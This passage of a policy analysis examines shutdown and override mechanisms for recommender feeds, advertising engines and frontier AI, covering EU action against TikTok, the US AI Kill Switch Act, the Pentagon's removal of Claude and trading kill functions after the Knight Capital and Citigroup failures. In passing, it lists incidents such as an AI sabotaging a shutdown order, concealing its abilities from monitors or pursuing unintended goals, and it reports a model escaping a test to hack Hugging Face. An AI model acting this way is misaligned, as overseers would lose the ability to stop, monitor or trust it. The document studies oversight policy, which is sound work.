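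TikTok already has some controls of this kind, but the Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission also considers TikTok's "dispersion" methods, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos, ineffective. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. TikTok said that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

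TikTok's risk report offers little support for that reply. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether a user is still getting a fifth video in a row on the same sad theme.

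Martin cites Bloomberg as reporting that TikTok had withheld the measures against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. One user in that group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't establish whether the measures would have helped him, but TikTok could compare the control group with other users to find out whether the measures reduced repetition. Isola finds this evidence missing from the report.

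Outsiders can sometimes detect the harm themselves. The Commission's investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. But they spent two and a half years developing their methods. Dittmer, drawing on Amnesty International's research on TikTok, criticises the DSA for relying on platforms' own reports and leaving regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design rules and a requirement that companies prove they comply.

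The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission can legitimately force a redesign whose first effect could be to "shatter" a platform's value to creators and advertisers. Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate as well as effective, so these losses count legally. But if they counted for too much, platforms would become harder to regulate as more people depended on them.

TikTok and Meta can now examine the evidence and respond. The Commission could then confirm a breach and fine them, or accept binding commitments, as it did in an earlier case about TikTok's public archive of advertisements. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, those commitments addressed all the concerns in that case and had deadlines of two to twelve months. However, the archive earns TikTok nothing, so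 TikTok had less reason to resist than it has over its main feed. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

### How many people leave the ranked feed?

Public evidence about the use of non-profiled feeds is thin. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls adoption under Article 38 "modest" but gives no figure. The Commission also seems to have lacked good data, since in August 2025 it sought a contractor to study, among other things, how often users switch.

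People's intentions to opt out of personalised recommendations appear to differ widely from their behaviour. In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20 per cent said they would opt out, but actual use of optional controls is often far lower. By March 2025, 2.6 million people in the EU had set TikTok to filter out particular words or hashtags. *TikTok and EU regulation* (Mildebrath and Daale, 2025) reports that TikTok had 159 million monthly users there, so about 1.6 per cent used the filter. This is only a rough guide to how many people would opt out, because blocking a few words is a different choice from leaving the ranked feed.

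Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder shows how a company can make low uptake sound high. Meta announced that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. Internal documents showed that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. Both figures can be true, because if 20 in every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 18 keep it, 90 per cent have kept it and 1.8 per cent are using it. Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after its launch. Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want it", in a trial covered by The Jerusalem Post.

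People may use a feed more when they can find it easily. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed before the study began. The share among all X users may have been different, but the result suggests that low use on another platform does not necessarily mean that few people want the option.

Mosseri has told Australian journalists that when people turn Instagram's ranking off, engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent and satisfaction also drops sharply. The Next Web objects that lower engagement is what Australian lawmakers are hoping for. That doesn't address the drop in satisfaction, which is bad for users. The article also suggests that adoption in Europe is modest because platforms have hidden the option well. That may be true, but people may also have tried the chronological feed, disliked it and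 gone back.

Australia's planned Digital Duty of Care law would require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want a personalised feed or one from the accounts they follow, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to A$109.2 million. Users' choices could help settle why few people turn off personalised ranking. If most chose the personalised feed after a clear question, it would be much harder to blame hidden menus.

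### What an individual opt-out can't change

Even a popular opt-out may do little to reduce total harm. Suppose 100 users see an average of ten harmful posts a week each, or 1,000 in all, and a non-profiled feed would halve that number for anyone who chose it. If two average users switch, the total falls to 990, and if 20 switch, it falls to 900. But the users who switch may be those who see the fewest harmful posts. If those 20 had been seeing only two a week each, the total would fall only to 980, and the most exposed users would see as many as before.

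A user who opts out also has no control over what the recommender does with their posts, or over what it shows their children, colleagues and fellow voters. Creators still write for people who use the ranked feed, and the user still follows the accounts they found through earlier recommendations.

The advertising engine also keeps running. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, Meta committed to offering users a choice between fully personalised and less personalised advertisements from January 2026, according to the European Commission (2025). A Dutch user can now choose both a chronological feed and less personalised advertisements, but Meta will still auction each advertising slot using some personal data.

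Opt-outs may still make a wider shutdown easier. Meta must now keep a chronological feed working every day for the Dutch users who choose it, and has already had to fix faults that appeared when it made the choice permanent. A fallback in daily use is more dependable than one that engineers test occasionally. But if 2 per cent of users have chosen the chronological feed, Meta would have to serve it to fifty times as many people at once if it switched ranking off for everyone.

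## Would a legally required kill switch reach these systems?

Unlike the Digital Services Act, a bill in the US Congress would give the federal government direct power to shut down some AI systems. Its sponsors had powerful general-purpose models in mind, but a large advertising engine could meet their definitions and a large recommender might. The main obstacle is that the government could use the power only after certain kinds of incident, which include few of the harms people blame on recommenders.

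### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office pointed out that developers of the most powerful models have no legal duty to keep a working way to stop them. It also cited two recent events. An OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

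The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The rule would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

If the Secretary decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to act in proportion to the incident's "nature and immediacy". The company must preserve the model and its records, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed, which the government then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but must comply in the meantime, and the request fails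 if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, with no overall limit, unlike the Dutch penalty against Meta. But Meta's revenue averaged about $700 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the higher penalty would be less than 3 per cent of its revenue. A company that expected to lose more than $20 million a day from a shutdown would lose less by paying the penalty, although the Attorney General could also take the company to court.

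### What the bill does about dependence

When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider measures ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off. One is to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Both clauses reflect the concern that stopping a system can do damage, but neither directly requires a company to do anything. The Secretary could consider backups without requiring them. Also, most of the operations that depend on a company's system belong to its customers. OpenAI can keep an older model available, as it did when users missed GPT-4o, but it can't rebuild a customer's software or retrain the customer's staff.

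The bill is even weaker on dependence once an emergency begins. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary has no explicit duty at that point to weigh the disruption the order itself would cause, which is c in the off-switch game. A sensible Secretary would presumably consider hospitals and power stations anyway, but unsold heaters and lost advertising sales are unlikely to count as disruption to critical infrastructure.

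The bill also sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. A company couldn't end the shutdown when the costs rose, as Facebook did with its emergency measures. But its customers wouldn't know whether to prepare for three days without the system or three months.

### Applying the definitions to a feed and an auction

| Test in the bill | Large recommender | Large advertising engine |
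|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Did its development take more than $100 million of computing? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Can third parties use it through an interface or hosted service? | Unclear | Probably |
| Did it bring in at least $500 million in the previous year? | Unclear | Yes, at the largest companies |
| Has a covered incident occurred? | Rarely | Possibly, after large-scale fraud |

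The first test is easy to meet, because the bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The cost of computing is harder to assess because companies keep retraining these systems. Suppose a platform keeps its recommender up to date using 4,000 chips that would each cost $3 an hour to rent. One day's training costs $288,000 and a year's costs $105 million. The recommender exceeds the threshold if the whole year counts towards its development, but falls far short if only the latest update counts. The Secretary would have to choose a method and decide whether to include failed experiments and earlier models.

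A recommender could also come under the bill through a model it shares with other systems. The bill covers companies that operate a system incorporating covered technology, if they meet the other tests. If the language model that analyses Instagram posts counted as covered technology, an order to stop it could disrupt the feed, even if the incident behind the order had nothing to do with ranking.

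Third parties clearly use an advertising engine, because advertisers set it tasks through an online interface. Someone scrolling through Instagram also uses a hosted service, but only receives the recommender's output and cannot set it tasks. Froomle, which sells recommendation software to other businesses, fits this part of the definition better than Instagram does, but is presumably much too small to meet the revenue test.

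Meta's automated advertising tools bring in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, over 150 times the threshold. A feed earns nothing directly, so Meta's lawyers could argue that all the money comes from the advertising engine. The government's lawyers could reply that without the feed there would be nowhere to put the advertisements. For Netflix, someone would have to decide what share of subscription revenue comes from the recommender.

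### Would the harm count as an incident?

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
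- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A recommender that fills a teenager's feed with sad videos because she watches them to the end is optimizing for the goal its operator chose. The company hasn't lost control in the bill's sense, even if it regrets the result. To rely on the second category instead, the government would have to show that the conduct was unintended and that it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

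Fraudulent advertisements are a more promising case, since large scams can easily cost victims more than $100 million in total. Meta bans such advertisements, which suggests that it doesn't intend its engine to show them. But the engine sells slots to fraudsters as it would to any other advertiser, and the fraudsters take the victims' money. The internal documents Reuters obtained also show that Meta expected a lot of revenue from banned advertisements. Expecting a result isn't the same as intending it, so lawyers could dispute at length whether Meta intended its engine to show them.

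The fault that made Facebook spread posts it was meant to demote comes closer to loss of control. One of the bill's examples of loss of control is a system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in "critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context". The government would still have to persuade a court that a programming error counts as pursuing a goal and that a news feed is a high-stakes context.

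The bill's wording on sabotage could cover people as well as AI systems. Concealment counts only if the AI system itself does it, but the bill doesn't say who has to commit the sabotage. If employees secretly restarted a recommender after a lawful order to stop it, their interference might count as an incident. This would help only after someone with the authority to order a shutdown had done so.

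The Secretary can revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, and so could settle most of the doubts about training costs and revenue. The bill gives the Secretary no similar power over the list of incidents, so Congress would probably have to amend that list before the switch could be used against ordinary harm from engagement-based ranking.

Even the events that prompted the bill may not qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu's office objected to the capabilities of the two Anthropic models, but an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened.

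In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, arguing that people must remain in control of complex AI systems.

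### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Staff at the organisation using the system hold this control, so it isn't a central off-switch for regulators.

The Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for, not by what it cost to train. Its list of high-risk uses includes education, hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary recommenders or advertising engines. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

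Article 14 does cover some specialised systems. The list includes software intended to place targeted job advertisements and software intended to influence how people vote. An engine built for recruiters would therefore probably need a stop function. It is less clear whether a general advertising engine that carries job advertisements among many others would need one. A social feed that affected an election without anyone intending it to would not meet the definition.

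Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed that to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Why the British government refused

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords asked the British government in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The other half of the problem in the title is British companies' reliance on foreign technology, which a power to switch that technology off would not reduce.

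The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government's main argument was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available abroad or if developers elsewhere built similar ones, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

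Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI, found the decision understandable. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, an article in the Slovene technology magazine Monitor, reports his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure they use. Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal at that point, although the article's headline says it had rejected it.

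The government's argument is persuasive for a model that someone could use abroad to attack British computers, but much weaker for a recommender, which affects people mainly by choosing what they see. If Britain required a platform to stop ranking posts for British users, they would no longer get a ranked feed, even if the platform kept ranking posts in France. Ranking abroad would still affect them somewhat, because they would see posts written to succeed in ranked feeds there. For a recommender, the more serious objection to a national switch is the disruption it would cause at home.

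### One switch or many controls?

Experts disagree about whether "kill switch" is a useful description. Hall spoke to several of them for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in *Scientific American*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers a local switch "technically trivial", because a company can cut the power or network connection to its own servers. He thinks stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

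Vermeer doubts whether anyone would use the switch. Shutting a system down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage and disrupts its operations, so companies have reasons not to do it even where the switch is easy to build. The history of Meta's advertising enforcement supports him. A legal order would partly solve this problem by taking the decision away from the company that would lose money. But the government would then face complaints from the advertisers, creators and shops that relied on the system, and might hesitate for similar reasons.

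Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the idea of a single switch is "reductive" when so many technologies are interconnected. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thinks these controls will fail unless a company has decided in advance how to respond. Both points apply to the imaginary shop, where one engineer can stop the recommender, but the shop also needs five fallbacks and an agreement about which team gets the analyst's help first.

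Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested designing data-centre chips to stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. This would overcome a weakness of Facebook's 2015 configuration system, in which a server that lost contact kept running on its last settings. But a failure of the messaging system would also stop the chips, possibly shutting down everything in the data centre.

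Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments should prepare a central "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery they would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers the present course of AI development likely to end in catastrophe. They want countries to build the switch before agreeing on whether to halt, because an agreement would be of little use if nobody could monitor the chips or enforce the restrictions. They argue that people who doubt the risk of losing control should still want this capacity, for example to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

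Baker's objection to a single switch doesn't defeat this Off Switch, because it includes institutions and emergency plans. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be difficult to build, would slow the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. They also focus on frontier AI, where a halt might have to stop a few very large projects. The same reasoning about preparation would lead to different work for recommenders. A government would have less need to track chips, because it already knows which companies run the large feeds, and more need to find out what those companies and their customers would use instead.

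### How the Pentagon gave up Claude

The US government's break with Anthropic is a rare test of a central order to stop using an AI system people already relied on. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

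On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the military got six months to phase out Claude because it was already widely embedded in national security systems.

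| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the first order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 6 March | Pentagon memo sets a deadline of 2 September | 7 |
| 26 March | California judge rules for Anthropic | 27 |
| 2 April | Second memo moves the deadline to 29 September | 34 |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington declines to block a separate designation | 40 |
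| Late August | California judge blocks the blacklist | About 180 |
| 10 September | Official says 90% of classified work has moved | 195 |
| 25 September | Appeals court upholds the separate designation | 210 |
| 29 September | Final deadline | 214 |
| 5 October | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, shows why replacing Claude was slow. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Palantir's Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, contained instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

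People also delayed on purpose. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. The conflicting court rulings probably encouraged such hopes. Other staff obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

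The Pentagon also allowed exemptions from its March memo, which covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare (CBS News). Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the exemptions were for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second memo, which was almost identical but restarted the 180-day period, giving everyone about four more weeks.

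The order eventually worked. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The California judge had ruled against the blacklist, but the Pentagon won in Washington, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering its next steps.

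BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirmed the move to other models. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, then said on television that the replacement had had no operational impact. Michael, who had defended the order, and Palantir, which sells the system, both had reason to play down the difficulties. Sankar's statement is also hard to reconcile with the reports of manual work in March, unless he meant only Maven or only the final result.

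The Pentagon still finished in about seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 that one contractor had feared for certification alone, partly because close substitutes existed. Its users now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and open models such as Nvidia's. A platform that stopped its recommender couldn't buy a rival's to replace it, because the rival's would have been trained on different users and posts.

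Vermeer was right that the mechanism would be the easy part. Blocking Claude on a network would presumably have taken very little time, and the Pentagon spent the seven months replacing what people had built with it. The delays also support Kahana's point about planning. Michael himself called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. If the Pentagon had already been running two models, it could have moved sooner and with less manual work.

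For Barnett and Scher's purposes, the case is a warning. The government was enforcing its terms of business and could wait, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would follow a serious incident. If the Secretary had ordered Anthropic to stop Claude at once, the Pentagon's staff would have lost it before Maven was rebuilt or the alternatives were approved.

### Models that nobody can recall

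A developer can't stop a model that its customers have downloaded and run on their own machines. A government that wanted to end its use would have to find the users and order them to stop.

The Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and contractors, and it required the contractors to report how far they relied on Anthropic. Presumably no similar list exists of every company that has downloaded a particular model, or of the products they have built on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary, when updating its definitions, consider how developers distribute their models, but it would not give developers a way to stop copies on other people's computers.

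## What can be learned from trading and banking, where such controls are required?

Banks and brokers must by law control their automated trading systems, and in Europe they must be able to stop these systems immediately. Regulators imposed these duties because a faulty trading program can lose large sums and disrupt prices for everyone else before anyone finds the fault.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

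Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs traded by mistake for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure back nine years in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

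The program, called SMARS, sent customers' orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS could split this "parent" order into ten "child" orders of 100. An old feature named Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer had enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

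In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight didn't require a colleague to check, so nobody noticed that the flag would still start Power Peg on the eighth.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent child orders continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold.

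Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor sounded an alarm. Several systems fed the account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

Knight Capital's staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to an earlier version often fixes a software fault quickly, but here the earlier version contained the faulty Power Peg code, which then started running on those servers too.

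By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Stopping SMARS couldn't reverse those trades, and Knight's loss came from the resulting positions.

Of the four conditions for an effective override, Knight most clearly lacked a mechanism that works in time. The SEC found that it had no procedure for halting SMARS when the system malfunctioned. Detection also failed, since nobody acted on the emails and staff later saw the growing position without knowing its source. It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop SMARS, but Knight had never told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, and they kept looking for the fault instead. Knight could presumably have met the remaining condition, that the organisation can bear the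 consequences, with ease, because each minute of trading added an average of $10 million to its eventual loss, whereas Meta earned money from banned advertisements for as long as it left them running.

### The rule Knight thought it was following

Knight's failure happened when a rule meant to prevent such failures was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, and most of it applied from July 2011. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

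Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

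One trading group at Knight had a better control, software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. A similar control linking SMARS to the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the cause.

### The European kill function

Rule 15c3-5 concentrates on preventing bad orders, while the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, covers stopping in much more detail. It requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest.

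The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm's kill function can combine several switches and procedures, as long as "a single decision" can withdraw all the firm's orders at once.

Several of the standard's requirements correspond to something Knight lacked:

| EU requirement | Position at Knight in 2012 |
|---|---|
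| Real-time alerts within five seconds | Main risk monitor gave no automatic alerts |
| Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | No procedure for halting SMARS |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions | No check of orders leaving SMARS against orders entering it |
| Review of every material change by a designated person | No second person checked the new code on the servers |
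| Staff training in how to keep the business running during a failure | No procedures to guide staff in a serious incident |

The automatic shutdown might have made the biggest difference. If Knight had set SMARS to stop after 1,000 repeated executions of one order, it would have shut down in under two and a half minutes, assuming the average order's 19,000 trades were spread evenly over the 45 minutes. Under the EU standard, the system must then stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Netflix's software, by contrast, reconnects a failed service automatically once the service responds again.

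The standard also requires that compliance staff always have direct access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. They need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. Before introducing an algorithm, a firm must test in a separate environment that it can switch the algorithm off in a stressed market. It must also test every year that its systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

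### Kill functions and circuit breakers

A kill function stops one firm's orders, while an exchange's circuit breaker pauses everyone's trading in a share or in the whole market. (Netflix's "circuit breaker" only stops one program from calling another.) The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the EU's companion standard for exchanges, covers exchanges' mechanisms for managing volatility separately from their members' duty to operate their own kill functions.

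Markets need both kill functions and circuit breakers because each can work where the other fails. A firm won't use its kill function if it doesn't realise that its own orders are causing the trouble, but a circuit breaker responds to the price, whoever is moving it. But a firm can also lose a lot without moving any one price far enough to trigger a circuit breaker. In 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the trading. A circuit breaker set at 10 per cent would have paused trading in those stocks, but Knight's order router, SMARS, could have continued trading many of the others.

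### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years after Knight's failure, a trader at Citigroup in London made a typing error that got past several compulsory controls. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, describes the error in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, but a data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The figure was therefore −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

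A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, and the system let the trader override them all at once without reading them, which the trader did. The warning about the basket's total size couldn't show the amount because of the missing data. A final pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

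| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Orders stopped by "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override | $248 billion |
| Orders rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Orders suspended after they had begun to trade | $163 billion |
| Orders never suspended | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value. Most of the rest went unsold only because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Even so, one European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

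The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but told nobody. As prices fell, its staff rang other desks and checked news services to find out why. Another team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the orders had stopped. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 "after several attempts".

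At Citigroup, the mechanism worked, though not on the first try. The mistake went undetected for ten minutes, and only the person who had made it recognised it.

### What the compulsory controls did not prevent

In 2013, Citigroup's New York desk introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the London desk had none until 11 days after the incident. London's hard block of $2 billion applied to each order, so a basket of 349 orders could be worth almost $700 billion without triggering it. A firm can have the kinds of control the rules require and still set them at levels of little use.

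Citigroup had also loosened another control. Its software suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far, and in March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident, and the higher threshold stayed in place for more than two years. Facebook, by contrast, withdrew its emergency protections within weeks of the 2020 election. Neither company had to show that conditions justified the setting it was using.

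The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them (*Final Notice*, 2024). The imaginary shop made a similar mistake when each team tested its fallback separately. The regulator had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses.

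The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The fines came two years after the incident, so they could only influence firms' later conduct.

Later reviews suggest that the main weakness is in how firms manage their controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some hadn't made clear who was responsible for these controls, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed a wider review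 prompted by the 2022 crash. It reports that most firms had such controls, but that the way they introduced and managed them was "not always robust".

Two failures can't show how many others the rules have prevented. Citigroup's loss was about a tenth of Knight's, but the firms, the errors and the markets all differed. The cases show that a firm can formally comply with the rules without knowing whether its controls would work together when something goes wrong.

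### Carrying on without a supplier

Financial regulators require firms to have a kill function and also to plan how they would carry on after a stoppage. The planning requirement is closer to the problem of operational dependence.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and most other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical or important functions. According to Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 28, a firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory obligations or harming the service its clients receive. It must document its exit plans and ensure they are "sufficiently tested". According to the text on Springlex (2022), a website that hosts EU laws, firms must also identify alternatives and plan how to move services and data away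 from the supplier.

ESMA's briefing similarly recommends that when a firm obtains a trading algorithm from outside, the contract should let the firm suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. The firm may then still need a replacement, which DORA's exit plan is meant to provide. The Pentagon, for example, could order its staff to stop using Claude but needed seven months to replace it.

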